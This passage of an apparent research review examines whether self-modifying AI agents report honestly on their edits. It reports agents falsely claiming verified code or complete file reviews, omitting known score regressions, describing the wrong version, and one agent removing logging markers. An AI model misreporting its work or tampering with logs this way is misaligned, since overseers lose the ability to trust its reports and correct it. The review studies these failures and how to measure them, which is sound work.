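| Of these, contradicted | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports in which an agent claimed completion and none of the 21 in which an agent admitted a shortfall. At the same rate, about five of those 21 would have been contradicted. The sample is small, and an admission is harder to contradict because it usually claims less. Still, a reviewer with limited time has a reason to check the claims of completion first.

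In four of the six false reports on agents built from scratch, the builder said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its code-repair program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The invented changelog about the test timeout has the same flaw.

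In another of the six, Qwen3.6 wrote that its web-research agent was complete and that all of the agent's citations led to real sources. The feedback from one round earlier showed a score of 5 out of 100 for both practice cases and no matching citations.

The most instructive report on an optimised agent came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was working on an agent for PinchBench, a benchmark whose tasks include summarising a meeting and handling a spreadsheet. The builder's second version raised the average practice score from 72.8 to 76.5, and its notes recorded four regressions:

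| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | 97 | 0 |
| Spreadsheet | 99 | 5 |
| Contract | 100 | 62 |
| System log | 36 | 22 |

The benchmark kept this version because later ones scored lower on average. In its final report, the builder gave the higher average but mentioned none of the four regressions, although it had identified them and written them down. In two of them, the score had fallen from near-perfect to almost zero. The builder also reported that two other tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but one of them had scored 36 and then 22.

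Another report described the wrong version. GPT-5.5, which was optimising an agent for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, wrote that the harness now tolerated a quirk in input files and saved its output without risk of leaving a half-written file. Both changes were in the fourth version. But the benchmark delivers whichever version did best on the practice cases, and that was the third, whose harness file was identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with. Any system that generates many versions and keeps the best can produce the same mismatch, including one that modifies itself, so a changelog should name the version it describes.

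Agents that builders had modified also made false reports. In 33 runs, builders added features to existing agents and delivered something Wang and colleagues could test. In 13 of these, the modified agent reported an outcome that its own logs or saved state contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once when the record showed it had not applied it at all. The study does not establish whether the builders' edits caused the false reports or whether the original agents would have made them too.

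### Claims to have read everything

To find out whether an agent examined the relevant files, a reviewer has to trust the agent's account or search the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such accounts can be trusted. Agents reviewed sets of files to plan a software team's work, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security, check a cloud configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. None of these tasks involved agents editing themselves.

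The researchers kept each set of files within every model's input limit. They did not break any tools or pressure the agents to hide anything, and they asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. An agent that did not mention the files it hadn't read had therefore left out information the user had asked for.

A program then searched the log for lines that appear in only one of the files. If any such line had reached the model, the program counted the file as touched. The test is lenient, since one line from a thousand-line file is enough. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the final report alongside the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted that it had not read them, said nothing about it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

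Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, usually 20 per model on each task. The figures below cover six of the models, with 100 runs each, and all twelve together.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
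| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they misled the reader, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning that they had left files untouched. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

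The models' ranking on honesty depends on whether omissions count against them. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed falsely that its review was complete, but it didn't mention the gap in more than half of its runs. Opus 5 was never silent on the subject, but it made a false claim in 36 of its 100 runs. If only false statements were counted, Grok-4.6 would appear the most honest of the six models.

Agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they had read less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they had read nearly all of it. The false claims were therefore not limited to cases where an agent had missed only a file or two.

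Agents that left gaps in their review also missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. An honest report is therefore not evidence of a thorough review, but a reader who sees an admitted gap knows there is more to check.

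Many agents can hand part of a job to subagents, copies of a model that work separately and report back. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Agents with subagents were more likely to touch every file. But when they missed some, they misled the reader in 83% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model. An agent that relies on subagents partly summarises their summaries, so its report can repeat a mistake that it had no evidence to notice.

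The rates are probably lower on easier work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model, or Anthropic's models generally, look worse. There were only five tasks, and the rates varied widely between them.

Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of o3, an earlier model that made false claims about its actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and they still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what the rate would have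 been without it. But it may have taught models to admit that a task is impossible without teaching them to admit that they stopped halfway through a possible one.

### What the developers measure

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, a document describing its tests and known faults. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 include a score for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' reports without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the kinds of misaligned behaviour in the model's coding work.

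Other honesty tests in the cards measure different behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often complies when an operator asks it, in the standing instructions called the system prompt, to assert something it knows to be false. The agents that overstated their file reviews had no such instructions, so a model could improve on one of these tests and get worse on the other.

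The tests also change over time. OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. A difference between two cards may therefore come from a new test as well as a new model.

Two tests of Fable 5 gave very different rates of false reporting. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency, cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code at a rate of 4.6%, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But when Smyth and colleagues had Fable 5 review files, it falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all runs and in 73.6% of those in which it had left a file untouched. The two tests use different tasks and count different things, so both figures can be right. Neither figure measures how often a self-modifying agent misreports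 its tests, because Fable 5 didn't edit its own harness and then report on the result in either test.

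## Whether the stated diagnosis shapes the edit

An agent can diagnose a failure and then make an edit it would have made anyway, even though naming the failure in the changelog implies that it influenced the edit. In October 2026, Rong He published a test of whether the diagnosis shapes the edit. If it does, the edit should repair the named failure more often than it repairs the parent agent's other failures, a property He calls directedness. The test found no sign of directedness in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It did find directedness when small models revised their own instructions, but many of those revisions lowered the score.

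### How the test works

Suppose a parent agent fails several tasks, and the system picks one of them, the target e, for diagnosis. Let Y(t) be 1 if the edited child solves task t and 0 if it doesn't. The directedness of the edit is

d = Y(e) − mean of Y over the parent's other failures

Say the parent failed five tasks and the child solves two of them. If the target is one of the two, the child has solved one of the other four, so d = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the target isn't one of the two, d = 0 − 2/4 = −0.5. A single edit provides very little evidence, so the test averages d over many edits.

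The comparison is fair only if the system picks the target at random, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A system that picked easy-looking failures would repair its targets more often than its other failures, even if the editor ignored the diagnosis. If the diagnosis has no influence, the child in the example would have solved the same two tasks whichever failure the system had picked, so the target has a two-in-five chance of being one of them. The average of d is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0. An average reliably above zero would mean that the choice of failure affected the edit.

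He took the idea from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who tested whether bacteria become resistant to a virus in response to exposure. They found that resistance comes from mutations that arise regardless of exposure.

Many standard significance tests assume that observations don't influence one another, but here one child's score affects which agents become parents later. He therefore uses an e-value, which measures evidence as the winnings of a gambler betting against the hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that if the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can reliably make money, so large winnings are evidence against it.

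The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on every edit that the child repaired its target. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(y − q)

where y is 1 if the child repaired the target and 0 if it didn't, q is the share of all the parent's failures, including the target, that the child repaired, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. In the example, q is 0.4. With a stake of 0.5, a win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.3 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the diagnosis has no influence, the average is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Twelve wins in a row would turn 1 unit into about 23.

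A gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 units, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the usual 5% level. This holds even when earlier results determine later edits, because each bet is fair given everything before it. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the published figure averages over twenty stakes from 0.05 to 1.

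### No sign of directedness in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The logs that Zhang and colleagues published cover six runs. Two used the full system. Two had no archive, so every working child replaced its parent. In the other two, the original agent made all the edits to its descendants. He could test the 145 edits that started from a failed task and produced a working child that then attempted the same task.

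| Run | Who edits | Edits | Targets repaired | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full system | The parent itself | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Polyglot, full system | The parent itself | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | The parent itself | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, no archive | The parent itself | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | The original agent | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | The original agent | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
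| All runs | | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

The children repaired 8.3% of their targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so the edits did not clearly do worse on their targets either. The e-value was 0.15, so the gambler lost 85% of the starting money. The result is similar without the two fixed-editor runs, where the agent wasn't editing itself. In the remaining runs, 9 of 114 edits repaired their target, against about 13 expected.

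A large effect would probably have shown up. He calculates that a more conventional version of the test would have had a 96% chance of detecting an effect if the diagnosis raised the target's repair rate by ten percentage points, roughly doubling it, and a 72% chance if it raised the rate by six.

There is little evidence that diagnoses help with tasks similar to the target, though a diagnosis could do so without fixing the target itself. For example, an agent that fails a Rust exercise might improve how it runs Rust programs. On Polyglot, failures in the target's language had an advantage of 6.0 points, compared with 5.4 expected from random picks. On SWE-bench, failures in the target's repository did no better than failures elsewhere.

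The proposals suggest one reason for this. Early in the full SWE-bench run, o1 diagnosed three different failures, in two repositories and for two different parents, and each time proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. The proposal was sensible, because the original agent's editing tool could only overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues had stated that limitation in the tool's description, which was part of the code o1 read along with the failed log, so o1 could have found the idea without the log. A changelog that presented line editing as the answer to any one of the three failures would have correctly named a failure o1 had examined, but it would have misled readers about how much that failure mattered.

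He also compared the wording of each proposal with its target task and with another task the parent had failed. In the full SWE-bench run, the proposal was closer to its own target 58% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits based on a diagnosed failure raised the score by an average of 0.33 points, and edits aimed at one of the designers' standing goals, such as "solve empty patches", raised it by 0.34. So diagnosing a particular failure gave the system no measurable advantage over working from a short list of standing goals.

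### How the score can rise anyway

The diagnoses may not explain the rise from 20% to 50% in the full SWE-bench run. A typical edit in that run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6, and the average gain from parent to child was 1.1 points.

He simulated the run assuming that edits have no effect on average. Some simulated edits helped and others did equal harm, with the same spread of effects as in the real run. The simulation also copied the share of edits that produced a working agent, the noise in the scores, and the system's rules for picking parents. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the best agent's median score was 51%, against 50% in the real run, and in nine runs out of ten its score was between 37% and 65%. The simulation also came close for the fixed-editor run (a median of 44%, against a real 39%) and the run without an archive (24% against 23%).

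Selection can do this because an agent that happens to improve is more likely to become a parent, and its children start from the higher score, while bad edits are usually not built on. Without an archive, the system has to build on bad edits as well as good ones, and the real run without an archive never got above 23.3% in 80 attempts.

The simulation takes its settings from the same runs it reproduces, so it cannot show that selection alone raised the scores. But the rise is still weak evidence that the diagnoses helped, because the simulation shows that scores could have risen the same way if the diagnoses had been irrelevant. The best agent's lineage could therefore include a diagnosis at most steps and end with a higher score even if the diagnoses contributed nothing.

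The full system still beat the fixed-editor version, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that self-improvement builds on itself. He finds a narrower advantage. Self-editing produced more working agents to select from, but better agents did not make edits that raised the score more. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The original agent's rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second.

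### What the test cannot rule out

Testing whether the edit repaired one particular failure seems fair, even though o1 has to propose a general improvement. An edit that removes the cause of that failure should repair it more often than it repairs a failure picked at random, unless all the failures have the same cause.

Suppose all of a parent's failures come from a tool that cuts off long output. An agent that correctly diagnoses and repairs the fault will fix all the failures equally, so d will be zero even though the edit is useful. This is because directedness measures whether the editor can tell one cause from another.

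The test can also miss accurate diagnoses if no edit to the harness could fix most of the failures. Suppose that two faults in the harness each cause 5% of the failures and the model's own limits cause the rest. A perfect editor repairs whichever fault it is shown, and picks one of the two at random when it is shown a failure it can't fix. It will repair 10% of its targets and 5% of the other failures. That five-point difference is smaller than the six-point effect that the test had a 72% chance of detecting. In the full SWE-bench run, about 17% of failures showed one of two measurable signs of trouble in the harness: no change to any file, or a conversation that exceeded the model's input limit. Some of the other failures may also have been fixable by an edit.

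Finally, a correct diagnosis can lead to an edit that isn't enough. If the agent needs both a better search tool and a better way of running tests to solve a task, an edit that supplies only one leaves the task unsolved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent also never sees the failure.

Given this result, a changelog's claim that "this edit fixes the failure on task 31" deserves little trust without a rerun of task 31. But the test didn't check explanations of failures, such as "Task 31 failed because the editing tool overwrote the file," and these may well be true.

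### Small models revising their own instructions

Experiments by He tested whether directedness appears under better conditions, in which the editor saw the failed question, its own response and the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of written instructions called a playbook. The same model then diagnosed one randomly chosen failure and rewrote the whole playbook. This is self-modification, though much simpler than editing a coding agent.

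This time the edits targeted the failed question the editor had seen. Of 27 usable revisions, 14 (51.9%) repaired that question, against 7.6 expected by chance. The repair rate for the other failed questions was 27.4%. The new instructions were worded as general advice, such as "answer based on the stated intent, not the outcome", but they were built around the trap in the target question. Their text was closer to the target question than to another failed question 90% of the time, and one revision included the target's answer.

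But the scores fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 of the 27 revisions beat the original playbook. The average revision corrected about 10 of the original's 37 wrong answers and spoiled about 44 of its 143 right ones. More than half of the spoiled answers ran past the length limit, were in the wrong format or had no answer line. The original playbook included an instruction to keep reasoning short and finish with a line beginning "Answer:", and two-thirds of the revisions reworded or dropped it. More lenient scoring and extra room for long responses cut the average loss to 9.8 points.

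An agent could truthfully write in its changelog that it made one of these revisions in response to a particular failure and that the revision fixed it, even though the revision made the agent worse overall.

In a second study, He kept the target failure the same but showed the editor either that failure or another from the same category of question. With Qwen3-4B, seeing the target raised the chance of repairing it by 20 points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). With Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. The agent's length and format instructions were now outside the editable text, and the damage was much smaller. Revisions to Qwen3-4B's sound playbook lowered its accuracy on held-out questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The two studies also differ in other ways, so protecting the instructions may not fully explain the smaller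 damage.

The same study includes a real case of the shared cause that the test can't detect. An agent answered questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs, which relied on a library of helper functions that it could also edit. The library contained planted bugs, one of which made a function read only the first page of a customer's orders. When each edit was confined to the relevant part of the harness, the agent repaired 56% of its targets after seeing the target, 54% after seeing another failure of the same type and 17% after seeing a failure of a different type. A similar failure was about as useful as the target because the same bug caused both. The confined edits also produced the largest gains on held-out questions, 11 points on average, even though they showed essentially no directedness between similar failures.

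Knowing where to edit mattered at least as much as seeing the right failure. In one condition, Qwen3-4B had a playbook with a harmful rule about arithmetic, but the failure it saw came from a different category. When it rewrote the whole playbook, it corrected its answers to 8% of the held-out questions that the rule had made it get wrong. When it could change only the arithmetic section, it corrected 65%, but the experimenter had chosen that section and so had supplied the most useful part of the diagnosis.

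### A rule the agent had followed

In the first study, He added bad rules to the playbook to compare diagnoses with a known cause. Under one rule, Qwen3-4B had to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Under another, it had to write answers to counting questions in words, so it wrote "five" where the scoring program required "5". A third rule, about navigation questions, had no effect because the model didn't follow it.

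With these rules in place, there were failures to repair. Of 28 revisions, 17 (60.7%) repaired the failure they targeted, compared with a repair rate of 24.4% for other failures, and 21 raised the score. The average gain was 5.4 points.

In 18 of the 28 cases, one of the bad rules had caused the failure the editor saw. None of the 18 diagnoses described the rule as wrong.

The playbook's rounding rule required the agent to round every arithmetic result, but five of six diagnoses blamed the agent for rounding when the problem didn't require it. According to one, the agent had "incorrectly applied the rounding rule" to −37, though it had applied the rule correctly. The mistaken diagnoses still identified the right line. All five revisions limited rounding to problems that require it and repaired their target.

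The diagnosis mentioned the counting rule in 7 of 12 cases, and in 6 of those it wrongly said that the agent had failed to follow the rule. The editor could see that the response gave the number as a word and that the correct answer was a numeral. None of the 12 revisions removed the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly. Here the diagnosis probably did shape the edit and make things worse.

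The original prompt told the editor to keep the rules about the final answer's format, which may have protected the counting rule. He repeated the test with a prompt that let the editor change any rule except the one requiring an "Answer:" line. One of 11 revisions removed the counting rule's effect, compared with none of 11 under the original prompt. The restriction was therefore not the only obstacle, but 11 cases are too few to measure its effect precisely.

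The paper contradicts itself about who classified the 18 diagnoses. The section on the experiment says the only coder was the AI assistant named in the statement on AI use, which is Claude. The closing statement says He personally classified all 18 and checked each one. Under either account, nobody independently coded the diagnoses a second time. The main finding is still easy to check, because the files published with the paper include the diagnoses and the agent's responses. For example, one diagnosis says the agent "failed to follow the playbook's specific rule for counting questions", and readers can check whether the response gave the number in words.

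### Wrong feedback, better prompts

Accurate feedback may matter less than it seems if a mistaken diagnosis can lead to a successful repair. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving a model false information about its mistakes. They studied prompt optimisation, in which a fixed program asks a model to improve a prompt, rather than an agent editing its own harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet both answered the questions and rewrote the prompt.

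In each round, the model answered three questions, compared its answers with the supplied solutions, explained how the prompt should change and wrote a new one. In some runs, Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct solutions with wrong ones. On a multiple-choice science test, for example, they marked the option after the right answer as correct. They did the same with a set of logic puzzles and a set of arithmetic problems that used made-up operators.

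Prompts written from wrong solutions did not score significantly worse than prompts written from correct ones on any of the three sets. Leaving out the solutions lowered scores on the logic puzzles but not on the other two sets. Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the rewriting mostly adds general advice that doesn't depend on which answer was right, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to avoid the length limit.

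With 30 runs per condition, the test had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss (0.8 standard deviations). The versions that tested each new prompt before accepting it had only 5 runs per condition and a 12% chance of detecting a loss that large. These versions are the most relevant because they most resemble a self-modifying agent with a selection step, but they provide the weakest evidence.

One case shows how a false diagnosis can help. Each logic puzzle asks which of three characters are telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer for one of them is "unknown". In one run, the model answered "unknown" for all three. A second model, acting as critic, replied that all three were telling the truth. This was false, since the right answer for one of them was "unknown". The next step generalized the criticism into a claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt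 all but forbade the answer "unknown".

The resulting prompt was one of the best in the experiment. When Melcer and colleagues tested its eight sections separately, only the section with the false claim mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give up early and answer "unknown", which was usually wrong, so banning that answer helped more than it hurt. Runs with accurate feedback usually produced milder and more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before giving up, but the model often didn't follow it fully. A changelog for the better-performing prompt would have justified the ban with a false statement about the puzzles.

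These results fit the playbook experiments. Feedback about a particular question can steer an edit towards that question, but the overall score depends more on how the edit affects all the other questions. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that the diagnosis behind an edit was right.

However, *STEVE* (2026), also on prompt optimisation, found that one round of feedback on questions the model had got wrong raised accuracy, while one round on questions it had got right lowered accuracy sharply. Examining a failure can be useful even if the details of the diagnosis are unreliable, because the failure may reveal a general weakness.

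### When an accurate diagnosis helps

Other experiments remove the diagnosis, or make it worse, and measure the effect on the agent. In *Position* (2026), the paper behind A-Evolve, Claude Sonnet 4.5 edits the harness of an agent that runs on a different model. When the editor skipped the diagnosis and worked directly from the logs, its edits tended to hide errors rather than fix them. The system did worse than it had with the diagnosis, but still better than the unedited agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, later tried A-Evolve with GPT-5.4 on customer-service and coding tasks. The final agent was slightly less reliable than the original in three of four settings, so a diagnosis step can improve a method without making it dependable. *Beneath the Surface* also found that, across the four methods it studied, specific changes usually did better than generic reminders,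 which gives some support to editing in response to particular faults.

The benefit of a diagnosis may show only on unfamiliar tasks. *EnactOpt* (2026) describes a system that edits the harness of embodied agents, which control a body such as a robot's. When the editor was given only the task and whether the agent had succeeded, its edits raised the success rate by 3.75 points under familiar conditions and lowered it by 1.91 points under changed conditions. With a detailed diagnosis of the agent's decisions, both rates rose. But when the editor had the diagnosis without its guidelines for structuring edits, both fell below the starting point.

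It also matters where the diagnosis comes from. *Evo-Harness* (2026) compares three kinds of feedback for an agent that turns its experience into new skills. When the model judged for itself whether it had succeeded and what to learn, the agent ended up worse than if it had never changed:

| Feedback | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the harness | 29.54 | 63.67 |
| The model's own judgment | 27.96 | 61.67 |
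| Only whether the attempt passed | 29.86 | 67.33 |
| Error messages and test results | 34.02 | 67.00 |

On SWE-bench Lite, a bare pass-or-fail result worked as well as the full error messages, while on CL-Bench the details raised the score by about four points. In both cases the useful information came from outside the model.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about small models repairing programs, though this is not self-modification. The experiment included placebo feedback with the same layout and number of bullet points as the real feedback, but without its content. Models benefited from seeing concrete cases, found by running the program, where it gave the wrong result, but not from seeing their own failed code again.

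*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. The researchers collected 1,821 recorded attempts at tasks such as text games and travel planning. AI annotators marked where and why each attempt had gone wrong, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the main failures. The researchers then asked two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, to diagnose the same attempts. Both could tell about 94% of the time whether there was something to improve, but fewer than 30% of their diagnoses were right about whether, where and why the attempt had failed. Even when told where to look, GPT-4.1 named the right type of failure 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%.

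In a further test, agents stored lessons from past failures in their memory or prompts, then faced a situation where the same kind of failure could happen again. A fully correct diagnosis was strongly associated with avoiding the failure, but a partly correct one was not. This is a correlation, and easier failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. But if only complete diagnoses help, and models produce them less than a third of the time, the average edit will show little connection to the stated failure, even if some diagnoses are excellent.

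## Whether the predicted effects come true

A prediction is easier to check than a diagnosis, because the next round of tests shows whether the edit did what the agent expected. The agent only has to name particular tasks and write the prediction down before it sees the results. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system that requires such a prediction with every edit. About a third of the system's predicted fixes occurred, but its predictions of harm were little better than guesses.

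The system uses three agents, all running on GPT-5.4. One attempts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. Another analyses the failures, and the third edits the first agent's harness. These edits count as self-modifications, although the editor doesn't change its own prompt. The harness started with one tool, for running shell commands. Over ten rounds, the share of successful attempts rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

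### The change manifest

Each round has six steps:

1. The system runs the current harness twice on every task.
2. A program compares the tasks named in the previous manifest with the tasks whose results changed.
3. The system reverts edits that failed this check. Each edit is a separate commit, so the system can undo one and keep the rest.
4. The analysing agent reads the action logs and writes a report on each task, plus an overview of all of them.
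5. The editor reads the reports and the verdicts on its earlier edits, then changes the harness.
6. The editor records its new predictions in a change manifest, and the system saves the manifest with the new harness.

At the revert step, the editor's prompt also lets it improve an edit that seems promising. By round 7 the score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%. The editor revised two of its earlier edits instead of removing them, and the next round produced the best score of the run.

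For each edit, the manifest lists an identifier, a description, the files changed, and whether the edit is new, an improvement or a rollback. It also lists the failure pattern the edit addresses, the tasks it should fix, the tasks it might break, the kind of component it changes, and why the editor chose that kind over the alternatives. One edit from round 8 concerns the shell tool. The agent had been setting up a working website, checking it, and then deleting the page to tidy up. The edit blocks such deletions, and the editor predicted that it would fix several tasks, including configure-git-webserver.

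The manifest therefore covers four of the five kinds of claim about an edit, with no field for the tests that the editor ran. The loop scores only the predicted effects. The manifest also records the diagnosis and the reason for choosing a component, but no program checks them.

The editor may write only to the harness folder and the manifest. It cannot change the evaluation results, the software that logs actions, the program that checks answers, or the model's settings, and it may not delete the original rules in the system prompt. Without these limits, an editor could raise the score by disabling the checker or giving the model more time to reason. The limits also prevent the editor from tampering with the logging software, whereas an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was able to remove the markers.

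### Scoring a round of predictions

Precision is the share of predictions that came true. Recall is the share of actual events that the agent had predicted.

precision = correct predictions / all predictions

recall = correct predictions / all events

In a hypothetical round, an agent passes 12 of 20 tasks. It makes an edit, predicts that five of the failing tasks will now pass, and lists two of the passing tasks as at risk. In the next round, four of the failing tasks pass, including two it had named, and three of the passing tasks fail, including one it had named.

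| | Predicted | Happened | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Regressions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 33% |

The agent did twice as well as chance. If it had picked its five predicted fixes at random from all 20 tasks, its expected precision would have been 20%, because 4 of the 20 tasks were fixed, and its expected recall would have been 25%, because it named 5 of the 20.

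But 12 of the 20 tasks were already passing, so no edit could have fixed them. Four of the eight failing tasks were fixed, so random picks from those eight would have been right half the time. The agent's predictions were right only 40% of the time.

### What nine rounds showed

Lin and colleagues could score nine rounds of predictions. The figures are averages over the rounds.

| | Precision | Random guess | Recall | Random guess |
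|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The editor predicted fixes about five times as well as chance. The published baselines imply that in a typical round it named nine or ten tasks, and that about six tasks were fixed, about three of which it had named.

This comparison overstates the editor's advantage over chance, though, because the baselines match random picks from all 89 tasks, including those the agent already solved. At a success rate of about 73%, some 48 of the 178 attempts in a round fail, spread over 24 to 48 tasks. Random picks from those tasks would be right roughly 12% to 24% of the time. The editor was still right about 1.4 to 2.8 times as often. It also chose which failures to name, so it could favour the ones that looked easy. He's test of directedness avoids that problem by drawing its targets at random.

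A prediction can also come true because the editor keeps making it. The editor had predicted a fix for configure-git-webserver in at least three earlier manifests, but the agent still failed both attempts in round 7. The editor predicted a fix again in round 8, and this time the agent passed both. Someone who read only the round 8 manifest would think the editor understood the task better than it did.

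The editor did not predict some other fixes. In the first round it added eight general rules to the system prompt and listed 14 tasks that they should fix. It did not list a task about recovering a damaged database, in which the agent had seen five rows and guessed the rest from a pattern, although one of the new rules warned against generalising from a few visible samples. The agent had passed one of two attempts at this task before the edit and passed both in every later round, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

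The warnings about harm were much weaker. Over the nine rounds, the editor listed 43 tasks as at risk, and 5 of them regressed. It missed another 40 regressions. Random picks would have produced two or three correct warnings on average, and five or more about one time in ten.

Seeing that a task was not on the risk list gave a reviewer almost no information about whether it was safe. The nine rounds contain 801 task-round pairs, and the editor gave no warning in 758 of them. We calculate that the task regressed in 40 of those 758 (5.3%), compared with 5.6% of all pairs.

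The baselines imply about 52 fixes and 45 regressions over the nine rounds, so harm was nearly as common as benefit. A reviewer who believed the predicted benefits, and assumed an edit was safe when no harm was mentioned, would have badly misjudged a typical edit.

The editor probably predicts benefits better than harms because it designs each edit around failures it has just read about. The tasks that an edit breaks were mostly going well, so the editor has less reason to examine them. A reviewer can therefore use the predicted fixes to decide what to look at first, but has to rerun every task that used to pass.

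### A filled-in manifest from TRIAGE

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, adapted this design in a method called TRIAGE. The same model attempts programming tasks, 20 per language, and edits its own harness over three rounds. As in the original, the editor has to name the tasks that should pass and the tasks it might break. The next evaluation then shows which regressions the editor anticipated.

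They publish one manifest almost in full. Claude Haiku 4.5 was fixing bugs in C++ projects and had solved 2 of the 20 tasks. In 16 of the 18 failures, the benchmark had recorded no test results. The editor concluded that Haiku had usually fixed the bug but had also added cases to the project's test files. When the benchmark then tried to apply its own changes to the same files, the two sets conflicted and the tests never ran. The editor added an instruction not to modify test files, predicted that 16 named tasks would pass, and listed two as at risk.

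The score rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. The evaluation recorded one confirmed fix, four missed fixes and no unforeseen regressions, and gave the verdict "confirmed". Yang, Yang and colleagues take this to mean that most of the individual predictions failed even though the edit worked, but these counts cover only five of the 16 tasks the editor had named. At least eight of the 16 must have improved, because the rise in the score is worth about ten tasks and only two of the failing tasks were missing from the editor's list. The verdict was based on the overall score, since TRIAGE evaluates each round's edits as a whole.

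There is better evidence for the diagnosis than the tally. After the edit, conflicts over test files stopped being the main cause of failure, and problems with building and testing the code took their place. We would expect this shift if the diagnosis was right, whereas many different edits could have raised the score. Agents could also be asked to name in the manifest the type of failure that should become rarer.

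TRIAGE also has a defence against regressions that doesn't depend on the editor's foresight. When it chooses which version to keep, it uses

selection score = s − 2ρ

where s is the share of tasks the new version solves and ρ is the share of the best earlier version's solved tasks that the new version fails. Suppose the earlier version solved 10 of 20 tasks. The new one solves 12 but fails two of those 10. Its selection score is 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, well below the earlier version's 0.5, so it does not become the new best version.

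### Evidence that the edit took effect

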